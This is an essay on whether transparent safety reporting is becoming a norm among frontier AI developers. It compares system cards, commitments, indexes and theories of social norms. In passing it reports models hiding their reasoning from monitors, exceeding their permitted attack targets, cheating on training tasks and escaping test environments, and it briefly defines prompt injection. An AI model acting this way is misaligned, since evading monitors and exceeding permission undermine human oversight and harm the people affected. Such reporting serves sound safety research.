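# Whether transparent safety reporting for frontier AI models is becoming an established norm

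## Safety reports, and what makes a practice a norm

A safety report is a document in which an AI developer publishes the results of safety tests on a model. Testers look at whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and how well its safeguards hold up. Since 2023, the largest American developers have issued such reports with many of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and for most of that time no law required them to publish. Observers disagree about why developers continue to do so.

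The disagreement came up in a short public exchange on 3 July 2026. David Rein, a researcher who works on testing AI models, called long safety reports an important norm. Andy Jones asked whether it really was one and listed page counts: 319 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 for Google's Gemini 3, and none that he could find for Gemini 3.5. He then added 160 pages for Meta's Muse Spark.

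The Google entries need some correction. Google DeepMind did publish a card for one Gemini 3.5 model, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), in May. Google had held back the flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, so there was no public release for a report to accompany. That model was months behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*. The 26 pages for Gemini 3 are probably Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers only severe risks; Google puts its other safety results in a separate, shorter model card. Sometimes Google does not repeat the severe-risk tests for a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable.

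Page counts therefore depend partly on how a company divides its reporting among documents. This probably does not explain a twelvefold gap between Anthropic and Google, but the gap does not show that Anthropic disclosed twelve times as much. Jones's question is a good one, but answering it requires more than page counts, including clear definitions of which documents count as reports and what makes a practice a norm.

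### From model cards to risk reports

The model card, the oldest of these documents, began as a remedy for bias. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a one-to-two-page card. One of their motivating cases was commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, had found that such systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that the systems' errors disproportionately affected groups such as darker-skinned women. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper gives two example cards, for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

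Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's errors, who might use the card to seek redress. They also argued that developers could benefit, since buyers could compare models once cards became standard. They let companies keep proprietary training techniques secret. Their template has no section on weapons or on models escaping human control.

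OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* introduced those subjects in March 2023. "System" refers to the model together with the use policies, access controls and monitoring around it. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts and examined twelve areas of risk, including false statements, weapons, cybersecurity and economic effects. It compared an early version of GPT-4 that had minimal safeguards with the version it launched, to show some of what the safeguards achieved. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that the card was not comprehensive and that it had cherry-picked the examples.

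That card ran to 60 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, so the short record had already become a technical report. The distinction between "model card" and "system card" has since blurred. Google still publishes model cards, while Anthropic and OpenAI issue system cards. Few customers will read 319 pages, and the practical audience is other specialists. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, for instance, compares one Anthropic card with four of its predecessors and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge the reporting rather than the models.

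A safety framework, by contrast, sets out in advance which capabilities a developer regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Examples include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also has rules for when the company must report on risk, what it may redact and when outsiders review its reports. Without a framework, someone reading a system card learns how a model scored on a biology test but not what score would have led the company to hold the model back.

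Developers publish model cards and system cards when they release a product. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first "risk report", a format that goes beyond the analysis in its system cards and that it expected to issue every three to six months. The August edition had 186 pages and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), described a model more capable than any the company had released. The reports are intended partly for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company and has had the power to request external review of them since April 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the format and hoped other developers would copy it, but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

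In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report incidents, including near misses and cases in which a system causes death or serious injury, damages critical infrastructure or breaches computer security. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive these reports, but only governments would receive details of how companies train and build their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it from one another. Much of this reporting would not be public, so having few public incident reports is only weak evidence that a company isn't reporting incidents.

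### What the companies promised

For a few months after GPT-4, publishing a system card was simply something OpenAI had done. It became a promise in July 2023, when several companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They undertook to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, and the text lists what should go in it:

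- the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as a company can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that bear on appropriate use;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

The promise covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers. Read literally, it requires no report from a company that only catches up with the leader or that keeps its best model for internal use. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. Anthropic, at least, still treats its promises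 as current; in July 2026 it updated a public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents signed a second set of commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, is firmer than the White House text about frameworks but looser about reports. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The companies affirmed only as existing best practice that they would publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The text does not list what a report must contain or require a report for every release. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they implemented their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".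 Each company decides for itself when these exceptions apply, though it should share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The UK government went on adding signatories until February 2025. By then many had published the policies they promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, includes frameworks from at least ten of the original sixteen signatories. That is decent compliance with a promise to publish a policy, but it is weak evidence of whether the same companies publish test results each time they release a model, which was the practice Rein had in mind.

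### What a social norm is

A signed promise is not yet a norm, and neither is a regular pattern of behaviour. The most exact account of the difference comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. In her definition R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of individuals who

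1. know that R exists and applies to situations of type S, and
2. prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that (a) they believe enough others conform, and (b) they believe enough others expect them to conform, and may punish them if they do not.

The possibility of punishment in (b) is optional. Some people need it, and for others the expectation is enough.

The definition applies only where the parties' interests partly conflict but all could gain from cooperating. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, and her numbers can be applied to a stylised case of two rival developers. If both publish full safety reports, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one publishes, it gets 0 because it has exposed its weaknesses and methods, and its rival gets 4. A developer that cares only about these payoffs will withhold whatever its rival does,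 since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm-follower ranks the outcomes differently. It prefers mutual publication, then mutual silence, and ranks being the only one to publish last. It therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so mutual publication and mutual silence are both stable. Which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other, so the practice of publishing can collapse quickly once they start to believe that their rivals have stopped.

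That conditional preference separates a social norm from similar practices. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, in Bicchieri's example, because people would do it whatever others did. Driving on the right is a convention, because everyone wants to match everyone else and following the rule requires no sacrifice. A legal duty is backed by formal sanctions, whereas the sanctions for breaking a social norm, if any, are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. A developer might also publish because it thinks not publishing is wrong, whatever its competitors do, which Bicchieri would call following a moral rule. A developer could publish the same 300-page report for any of these reasons.

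A rule can be a norm for one population and not for another, so safety reporting might be a norm only among a few companies in San Francisco. A norm can also exist without people following it, if enough of them would conform if they had the right expectations. Bicchieri cites the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, which they would have had no reason to do without a norm of reciprocity. A developer that relabels a major release as a minor update may similarly be avoiding a norm of safety reporting. Jones's uneven page counts are thus compatible with Rein's claim, although they do not support it.

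Bicchieri describes what a norm is once it exists. The usual reference for how norms arise is Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* studies norms among states and distinguishes three stages. In the first, emergence, committed advocates persuade a critical mass to adopt a new standard. In the second, the cascade, others imitate the leaders because they want legitimacy and esteem or feel pressure to conform. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, people take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it.

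Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm would fail in its purpose without it, as a ban on land mines would without the states that produce them. The one-third threshold does not apply well to AI, because so few companies build frontier models. If there were six, two would meet the threshold, which is too few to be a tipping point. The idea of critical members applies better, because a reporting norm that leaves out the developer of the strongest model misses much of the risk that the reports are meant to reveal.

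### Four checks

These two accounts give four checks on whether safety reporting has become a norm. One is how many developers report. Bicchieri's condition (a) requires a record of conformity that others can observe, and the count must cover all frontier developers, including Chinese companies and those that have signed no commitment.

The count means little unless the reports share some minimum content, because people can't follow a rule, or object to a breach, without knowing roughly what it requires. The White House list is a usable baseline because it is specific and companies themselves accepted it. Length is a poor measure of whether a report meets that baseline, since a 30-page report that covers all four items conforms better than a 300-page report that leaves out adversarial testing.

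Another check is what happens after a lapse. Penalties, such as lost customers or public censure, would be clear evidence of condition (b), but a justification also counts. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Similarly, a company that releases a model without a report and then says the model is only experimental, or promises a card within weeks, concedes that people had reason to expect one. This evidence is weaker than a penalty, since a press office will answer almost any complaint. It would be worst for the norm if nobody remarked on a missing report.

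The last check, and the hardest to apply, is whether developers still report when doing so hurts them. A flattering report also serves as advertising, so a company may publish one out of self-interest, whether or not it follows a norm. The informative cases are those where the results are embarrassing, a competitor is about to launch, or the tests reveal something about how the model works. Once a statute requires publication, only disclosures beyond the legal minimum remain informative. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic argued for such a statute partly because developers could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. Evidently, one of the most forthcoming developers did not then trust expectations alone to sustain the practice.

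## The view that reporting is already a norm

Rein argues that AI companies could easily have published almost nothing. For most of the period since 2023, no law required more, customers bought the models anyway, and every unflattering test result gave critics and rivals something to use. Several companies nonetheless publish hundreds of pages with each major model. On this view, people who complain that the reports vary in length overlook how unusual it is that companies publish them at all.

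The comparison shows that something makes companies report, but not whether it is a norm, a moral conviction or self-interest. The case for a norm gets stronger if companies also report on releases that attract little attention, and if they include findings they would rather not see in the press.

### Inside one system card

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they share a system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through it in order. Its main parts are:

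1. the model's training;
2. tests for the severe risks named in Anthropic's safety framework, including help with biological weapons and the acceleration of AI research, with a report by METR on the model's capabilities;
3. cybersecurity;
4. safeguards, and how the model responds to harmful requests;
5. the model's safety as an agent, which covers influence campaigns and "prompt injection", where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read;
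6. alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

There is also an assessment of the model's welfare. About half of the headings in Mowshowitz's review concern alignment. They cover cheating on tasks during training, escapes from test environments, honesty, tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and attempts to read the model's internal workings.

Anthropic uses the results of biology tests to decide whether a model has reached either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with Mythos 5.2. One task concerned rare earths, a group of metals, and the other concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are presumably a safe stand-in for more dangerous ones. Graders estimated that reproducing the work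 without the model would have taken 15 working days, more than seven times as long as the participants had. The estimate for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 on the bacteriophage task and 14 on the rare earths task said they could not have finished in time without the model.

No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of small variations on existing research. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

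Anthropic still restricted access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone but has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to cure or harm.

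An outsider can thus follow most of the path from the test to the terms of release, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a result of thirty days, instead of fifteen, would have changed the verdict on CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it.

OpenAI's reporting on cybersecurity is better here, because it gives readers a fair idea of where the company draws the line between High and Critical, its top risk level. When it released GPT-5.6 in the summer, OpenAI explained that it had rated the models High because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not, in its tests, carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. OpenAI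 rated it Critical, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August, partly because early evidence pointed to that rating, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and used the time to tighten security and monitoring. At launch it blocked Astra from writing exploits but allowed defensive work such as reviewing code, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

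### Reports on minor releases

A company has an obvious commercial reason to publish something impressive alongside a flagship model, but much less reason to do so for a minor update. OpenAI's reports on minor updates are therefore the part of its practice that most supports Rein. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a public site usually called the Deployment Safety Hub, collects the company's reports. On 7 October 2026 the company posted OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to two existing models. Its headings include jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), mental health, false statements and deception of users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model meant for life scientists, four days later. The company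 posted a full card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

Legal requirements may explain some of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required large developers to publish reports on new frontier models since January 2026. But OpenAI was already writing system cards for updates before then. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, gives test results for that update. This points to a custom of reporting, though the results came out more than three weeks after the update.

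OpenAI may also have been responding to what others expected of it. It had launched an earlier site, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to update its test results between releases. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, this was a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. Publishing more in response to such criticism is roughly what condition (b) of Bicchieri's definition predicts, though it could also be simple public relations.

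Meta is a more telling case because it was late to publish long reports. It released its Llama 4 models in 2025 with only a brief model card. A year later, it published a report on Muse Spark that Jones put at 160 pages, about twice as long as OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6. This fits the second stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread, in which laggards copy the leaders to gain standing. Meta has kept issuing reports since. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns safety reports into trading cards, lists three for Meta models released in August and September 2026. The site has 28 cards covering nine developers, though more than half are for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

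In November 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to a different kind of system when it released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse and published a model card for it. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare move. Online platforms have relied on a handful of such classifiers, whose makers publish almost nothing about how well they work. No company wants to be the first to publish, partly for fear of criticism or legal liability. Child-safety technology is therefore a good example of Rein's alternative world, in which companies build systems that matter a great deal for safety and keep the test results to themselves. This suggests that companies withhold results by default, and that reporting on frontier AI is the exception that needs explaining.

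The card also shows why nobody wanted to publish first. OpenAI reported that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other classifiers may be no better, but nobody can tell because their makers do not publish. Like the lone publisher in Bicchieri's game, OpenAI is worse off for its openness, while its rivals avoid that harm. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the article, led the 2018 paper on model cards and had proposed them partly because of racial gaps in face recognition.

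SB 53 targets frontier models, so it probably did not require this card. The card is therefore some of the best evidence for Rein's view, although one card is not enough to establish a norm among the makers of such classifiers.

### Disclosures that embarrassed the discloser

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, when OpenAI was about to start selling GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model's "monitorability", meaning how easily people can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states this in its opening overview and discusses monitorability on pages 43 to 70, giving it more space than the whole section on alignment. Android Central reported at the top of its launch story that the model could hide its reasoning from internal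 monitors.

Other unfavorable results are weaker evidence of a norm. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time. That figure is alarming for a product then on sale, but OpenAI published it next to Astra's score of 0%, which made the new model look better.

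Anthropic faced more direct consequences for its candour. The card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, disclosed that the company had deliberately made the model less effective at helping people build competing frontier models. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog and linked to a post by Jonathon Ready, who complained that users would never know when this was happening. On 11 June Anthropic recorded in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) that it had replaced the safeguard with one that hands such requests to an Opus model, in line with Fable's other safeguards. Anthropic could have avoided both the objections and the change by leaving a paragraph out of a 319-page document.

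These cases make pure self-interest a less plausible explanation, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders see only the embarrassments that a company decided to publish, so they can't tell how often the two companies held back something worse.

### The argument over page counts

Rein spoke of long reports and Jones replied with page counts, but both are open to the objection that a longer report doesn't necessarily cover more. A card can be long because it repeats material. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of the Fable 5.2 card and earlier versions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that much of the material in the GPT-6.2 card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect, and he tried to skip it. Few people read these cards as patiently as he does, and a long document also makes it easier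 to bury information.

Repeated reporting is still useful, though, because it lets readers compare models. They can compare the figure of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 with the 8.4 days Anthropic had published for an earlier model. A long card also doesn't hide a fact very well if people like Willison and Ready find it within a day.

Some of the length also comes from new research. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the biologist Stephen Turner (2026) reports that the card's 16 pages on biological capabilities include tests he had not seen before. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, so the model can't recall them from its training data. The model gets a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. In *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card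 is 232 Pages*, the blogger kingjinsight defends length more broadly, arguing that the card covers nine areas, each with its own methods and examples of failure, and that each could have been a separate paper.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, would probably say they should have been papers. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he argued that a model card is the wrong format for the depth expected of a research paper. This is a serious reply to Jones, because it means a short card need not reflect shallow work. Shah's employer publishes the shortest reports on Jones's list, so he has an incentive to hold this view, though that does not make him wrong.

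A card covers the model that people are about to use, and it should come out when they start using it. Papers are nevertheless a poor substitute in this respect, because they come out when the research is ready and may cover an experimental model. Companies could put their methods in papers and keep the card short, as long as it still gives the results they based the release decision on.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a better standard than length, which is whether an outside reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard, and then to an account of the remaining risk. OpenAI's reporting on Astra's hacking skills comes close to meeting it. Anthropic's biology section also comes fairly close, apart from the missing threshold, which extra length would not supply. Rein's claim is easier to defend without the word "long". Under a norm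 that companies should publish the findings behind a release, OpenAI would get credit for its admission about Astra's monitorability, and Meta would get none merely for publishing 160 pages.

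## The view that reporting is the habit of a few firms

A sceptic can accept that OpenAI published an awkward finding about Astra and that Anthropic explains its biology tests at length, but still deny that reporting is a norm, because the good examples come from the same few companies. On this view, these firms publish because their leaders value it, other firms publish when it suits them, and little happens to a developer that skips a report. The record since early 2025 supports much of this, although two of the most quotable figures for it measure something broader than safety reporting.

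### The missing reports of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental, but the public could use the model. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a card, and contrasted the delay with the promises Google had made to the US government and in Seoul. Google published the card on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model, and a full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on 17 June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

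While Google's card was still missing, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. OpenAI had grounds for this, because the White House promise covered only models more powerful than the current frontier, and two days later it released o3, a stronger model, with a system card. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was exempt. A month later, after criticism, it published some GPT-4.1 results on its Safety Evaluations Hub. These covered areas such as harmful content and jailbreaks, but not dangerous capabilities.

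xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could hardly have made the same argument for Grok 4, which Musk presented on 9 July as the smartest AI in the world. The company published no safety report at launch and gave no official reason. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that it had run dangerous-capability tests, which only raised the question of why nobody could read the results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it too. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

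Both sides can cite these episodes as evidence. Critics quickly noticed every gap, and each company published something afterwards. Google and OpenAI both felt they had to justify themselves. The complaints from xAI's rivals are about as close as this industry comes to the disapproval described in Bicchieri's condition (b).

That disapproval was easy to ignore, though, because it came from journalists, researchers and politicians rather than customers. Five days after the Grok 4 launch, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The department must have started negotiating well before the launch, so it was not rewarding xAI for failing to publish a report, but the missing report evidently did not prevent the contract.

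OpenAI's response may have harmed the norm more than the longer delays did. A company that publishes late still accepts the norm, but one that decides for itself which models count as frontier models narrows it, and other companies can do the same.

Staged launches give companies similar leeway. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's strongest model on 28 October 2026 and advertised its cybersecurity skills. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November. If a company owes the public a report on release, it is not obvious which date counts as the release.

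### Whether Gemini 3.5 got a report

Jones had missed the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates it to 19 May, and Google announced the model at its I/O conference the same month. A newsletter post, *Model Drop*, nonetheless claimed that Google had shipped the model without a safety card. Its author may have written the post before the card was published, or overlooked the card. The post also criticizes Google for not classifying the model under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, so it is not a very reliable source.

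The seven-page card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies. It reports the model's own safety results in one small table of five automated measures.

To assess Gemini 3.5 Flash for severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on tests of a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of the "Critical Capability Levels" in the company's safety framework. It argued that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach those levels either, because it had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas. Google ran extra tests on cybersecurity because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold there. It said 3.5 Flash remained below the critical level but gave no score.

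Borrowing results in this way is reasonable for a weaker model. But according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026), Google was promoting 3.5 Flash as better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at coding and at agentic tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions by itself. The two statements can both be true, since a model may write better business software without becoming any more useful to someone making a weapon. Coding and hacking are more closely related, which is a good reason both for Google to have tested cybersecurity again and for it to publish the numbers.

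Google has continued the practice. In its card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind relies on its tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same grounds. A long chain of such comparisons would be risky, because several changes that each look immaterial can add up to a large one. Google did at least test 3.7 Flash directly, rather than relying on tests of an earlier model.

At I/O, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, noted on 16 July that the model had still not shipped, partly because of its coding performance. Google's list of cards, which runs to early November, has no entry for it, and the next flagship listed is Gemini 4 Argon. Google seems to have skipped the release.

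Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, which makes the seven pages published in May look odder. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation of users and loss of control over the model, and it describes outside testing in each area of misuse. Google can clearly produce a long report when it chooses to. A sceptic would object that the public got seven pages in May and over 90 in October because of how Google classified its products. Google could answer that it puts its effort into the model that advances its frontier, which is roughly what it promised in 2023.

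### Which companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of the industry. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six subjects. The grades for Information Sharing appear to strongly support the sceptics. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D or D-.

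These grades are less relevant than their name suggests. None of the ten indicators behind them directly measures whether a company publishes its test results. Reviewers considered whether companies disclose their system prompts (the standing instructions they give a model), publish a description of how the model should behave, have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and have a record of reporting serious incidents to governments. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly reflect the institute's own politics, and nobody can remove that part because reviewers chose their own weights.

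The Risk Assessment grades are more relevant to the question because they cover the tests companies have run on their current flagship models. These include dangerous-capability evaluations, controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders before release. The table lists both grades alongside what is known about each company's reporting.

| Developer | Reporting | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
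|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), with results on biology and cybersecurity; the Fable 5 card in June had 319 pages | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Card for GPT-6.2 (November 2026), with 16 pages on biology; the GPT-5.6 card had 77 pages in all | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Report on Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), more than 90 pages, covering weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | C+ | B- |
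| Meta | Report on Muse Spark (2026), 160 pages | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | First extensive card for a Grok model came with Grok 4.6; the institute had found no data on the ability to do AI research | D- | D |
| Z.ai | No safety framework; more open than its Chinese peers | F | D |
| Alibaba | No safety framework; discloses more than its peers about misalignment | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No safety framework | F | D- |
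| Mistral | No full safety framework; last of the nine overall | F | D- |

The grades rest on evidence gathered up to 3 June, so reviewers saw none of the autumn reports. A company can also get an F despite having published something, as Alibaba's row shows. Besides thin testing, the Future of Life Institute criticises other failings, including the leading companies' weakened pledges to pause development.

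The low grades for Chinese companies need careful interpretation because American and European developers are used to explaining themselves in public documents, whereas Chinese developers answer more to binding rules and government guidance. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for this reason. A Chinese company may well have tested more than it published, which would make its models safer than the grade suggests but would not help the case for a norm of public reporting. The problem also extends to Mistral, which is French, and xAI, which is American. xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began.

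Two developers, Amazon and Moonshot, are missing from the index. Moonshot is the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and its absence matters because *Model Drop* described Kimi K2.6 as a direct competitor to Gemini 3.5 Flash for buyers who care most about price.

On these grades, three companies test their models fairly well, Meta is some way behind, and five do badly, which is the sceptics' case at its simplest. The best reply is that the same three companies build the strongest models. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 18 November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, Claude Fable 5.2 second and Gemini 4 Neon third. If the population in Bicchieri's definition is the makers of the very best models, most of them report. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these three companies are the critical members.

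This reply works only as long as the risk comes from the leading companies' models. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy and the developer can't withdraw it. Such a model may be more dangerous to release without a report than a frontier model, even if it is slightly less capable. And with only three companies in the group, it is very hard to tell a shared norm from three separate habits.

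### A falling transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

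The team asks companies to submit a report about themselves, collects the information itself for those that don't, and discusses the scores with the companies. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how many people use it and how the company enforces its rules. A developer can lose points for not disclosing its water consumption or how it pays the people who produce its training data. The sections on risks and the measures built into the model against them contain only ten indicators, worth 10 of the 100 points.

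The 2024 and 2025 scores are also not directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the indicators changed in 2025 for the first time, and the team deliberately made several harder to satisfy. The 2024 average was also unusually high because companies could for the first time submit information they had never published, which accounted for much of the rise from 37 in 2023. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral stopped submitting, which probably explains part of its 37-point drop, although Anthropic also stopped and lost only 5 points.

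The drop in participation is better evidence for the sceptics than the drop in the average. Companies had been willing to answer a public request for openness, but a year later most were not. The more demanding indicators may have put some of them off. A few companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

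The findings on safety testing are more favorable than the headline result. One indicator covers whether a developer evaluates a model's risks before release and discloses the results at release, which is very nearly the norm that Rein had in mind. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations. They object that companies explain too little of their methods for anyone to repeat the tests, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. These are serious complaints, but they concern the quality of reporting that already exists.

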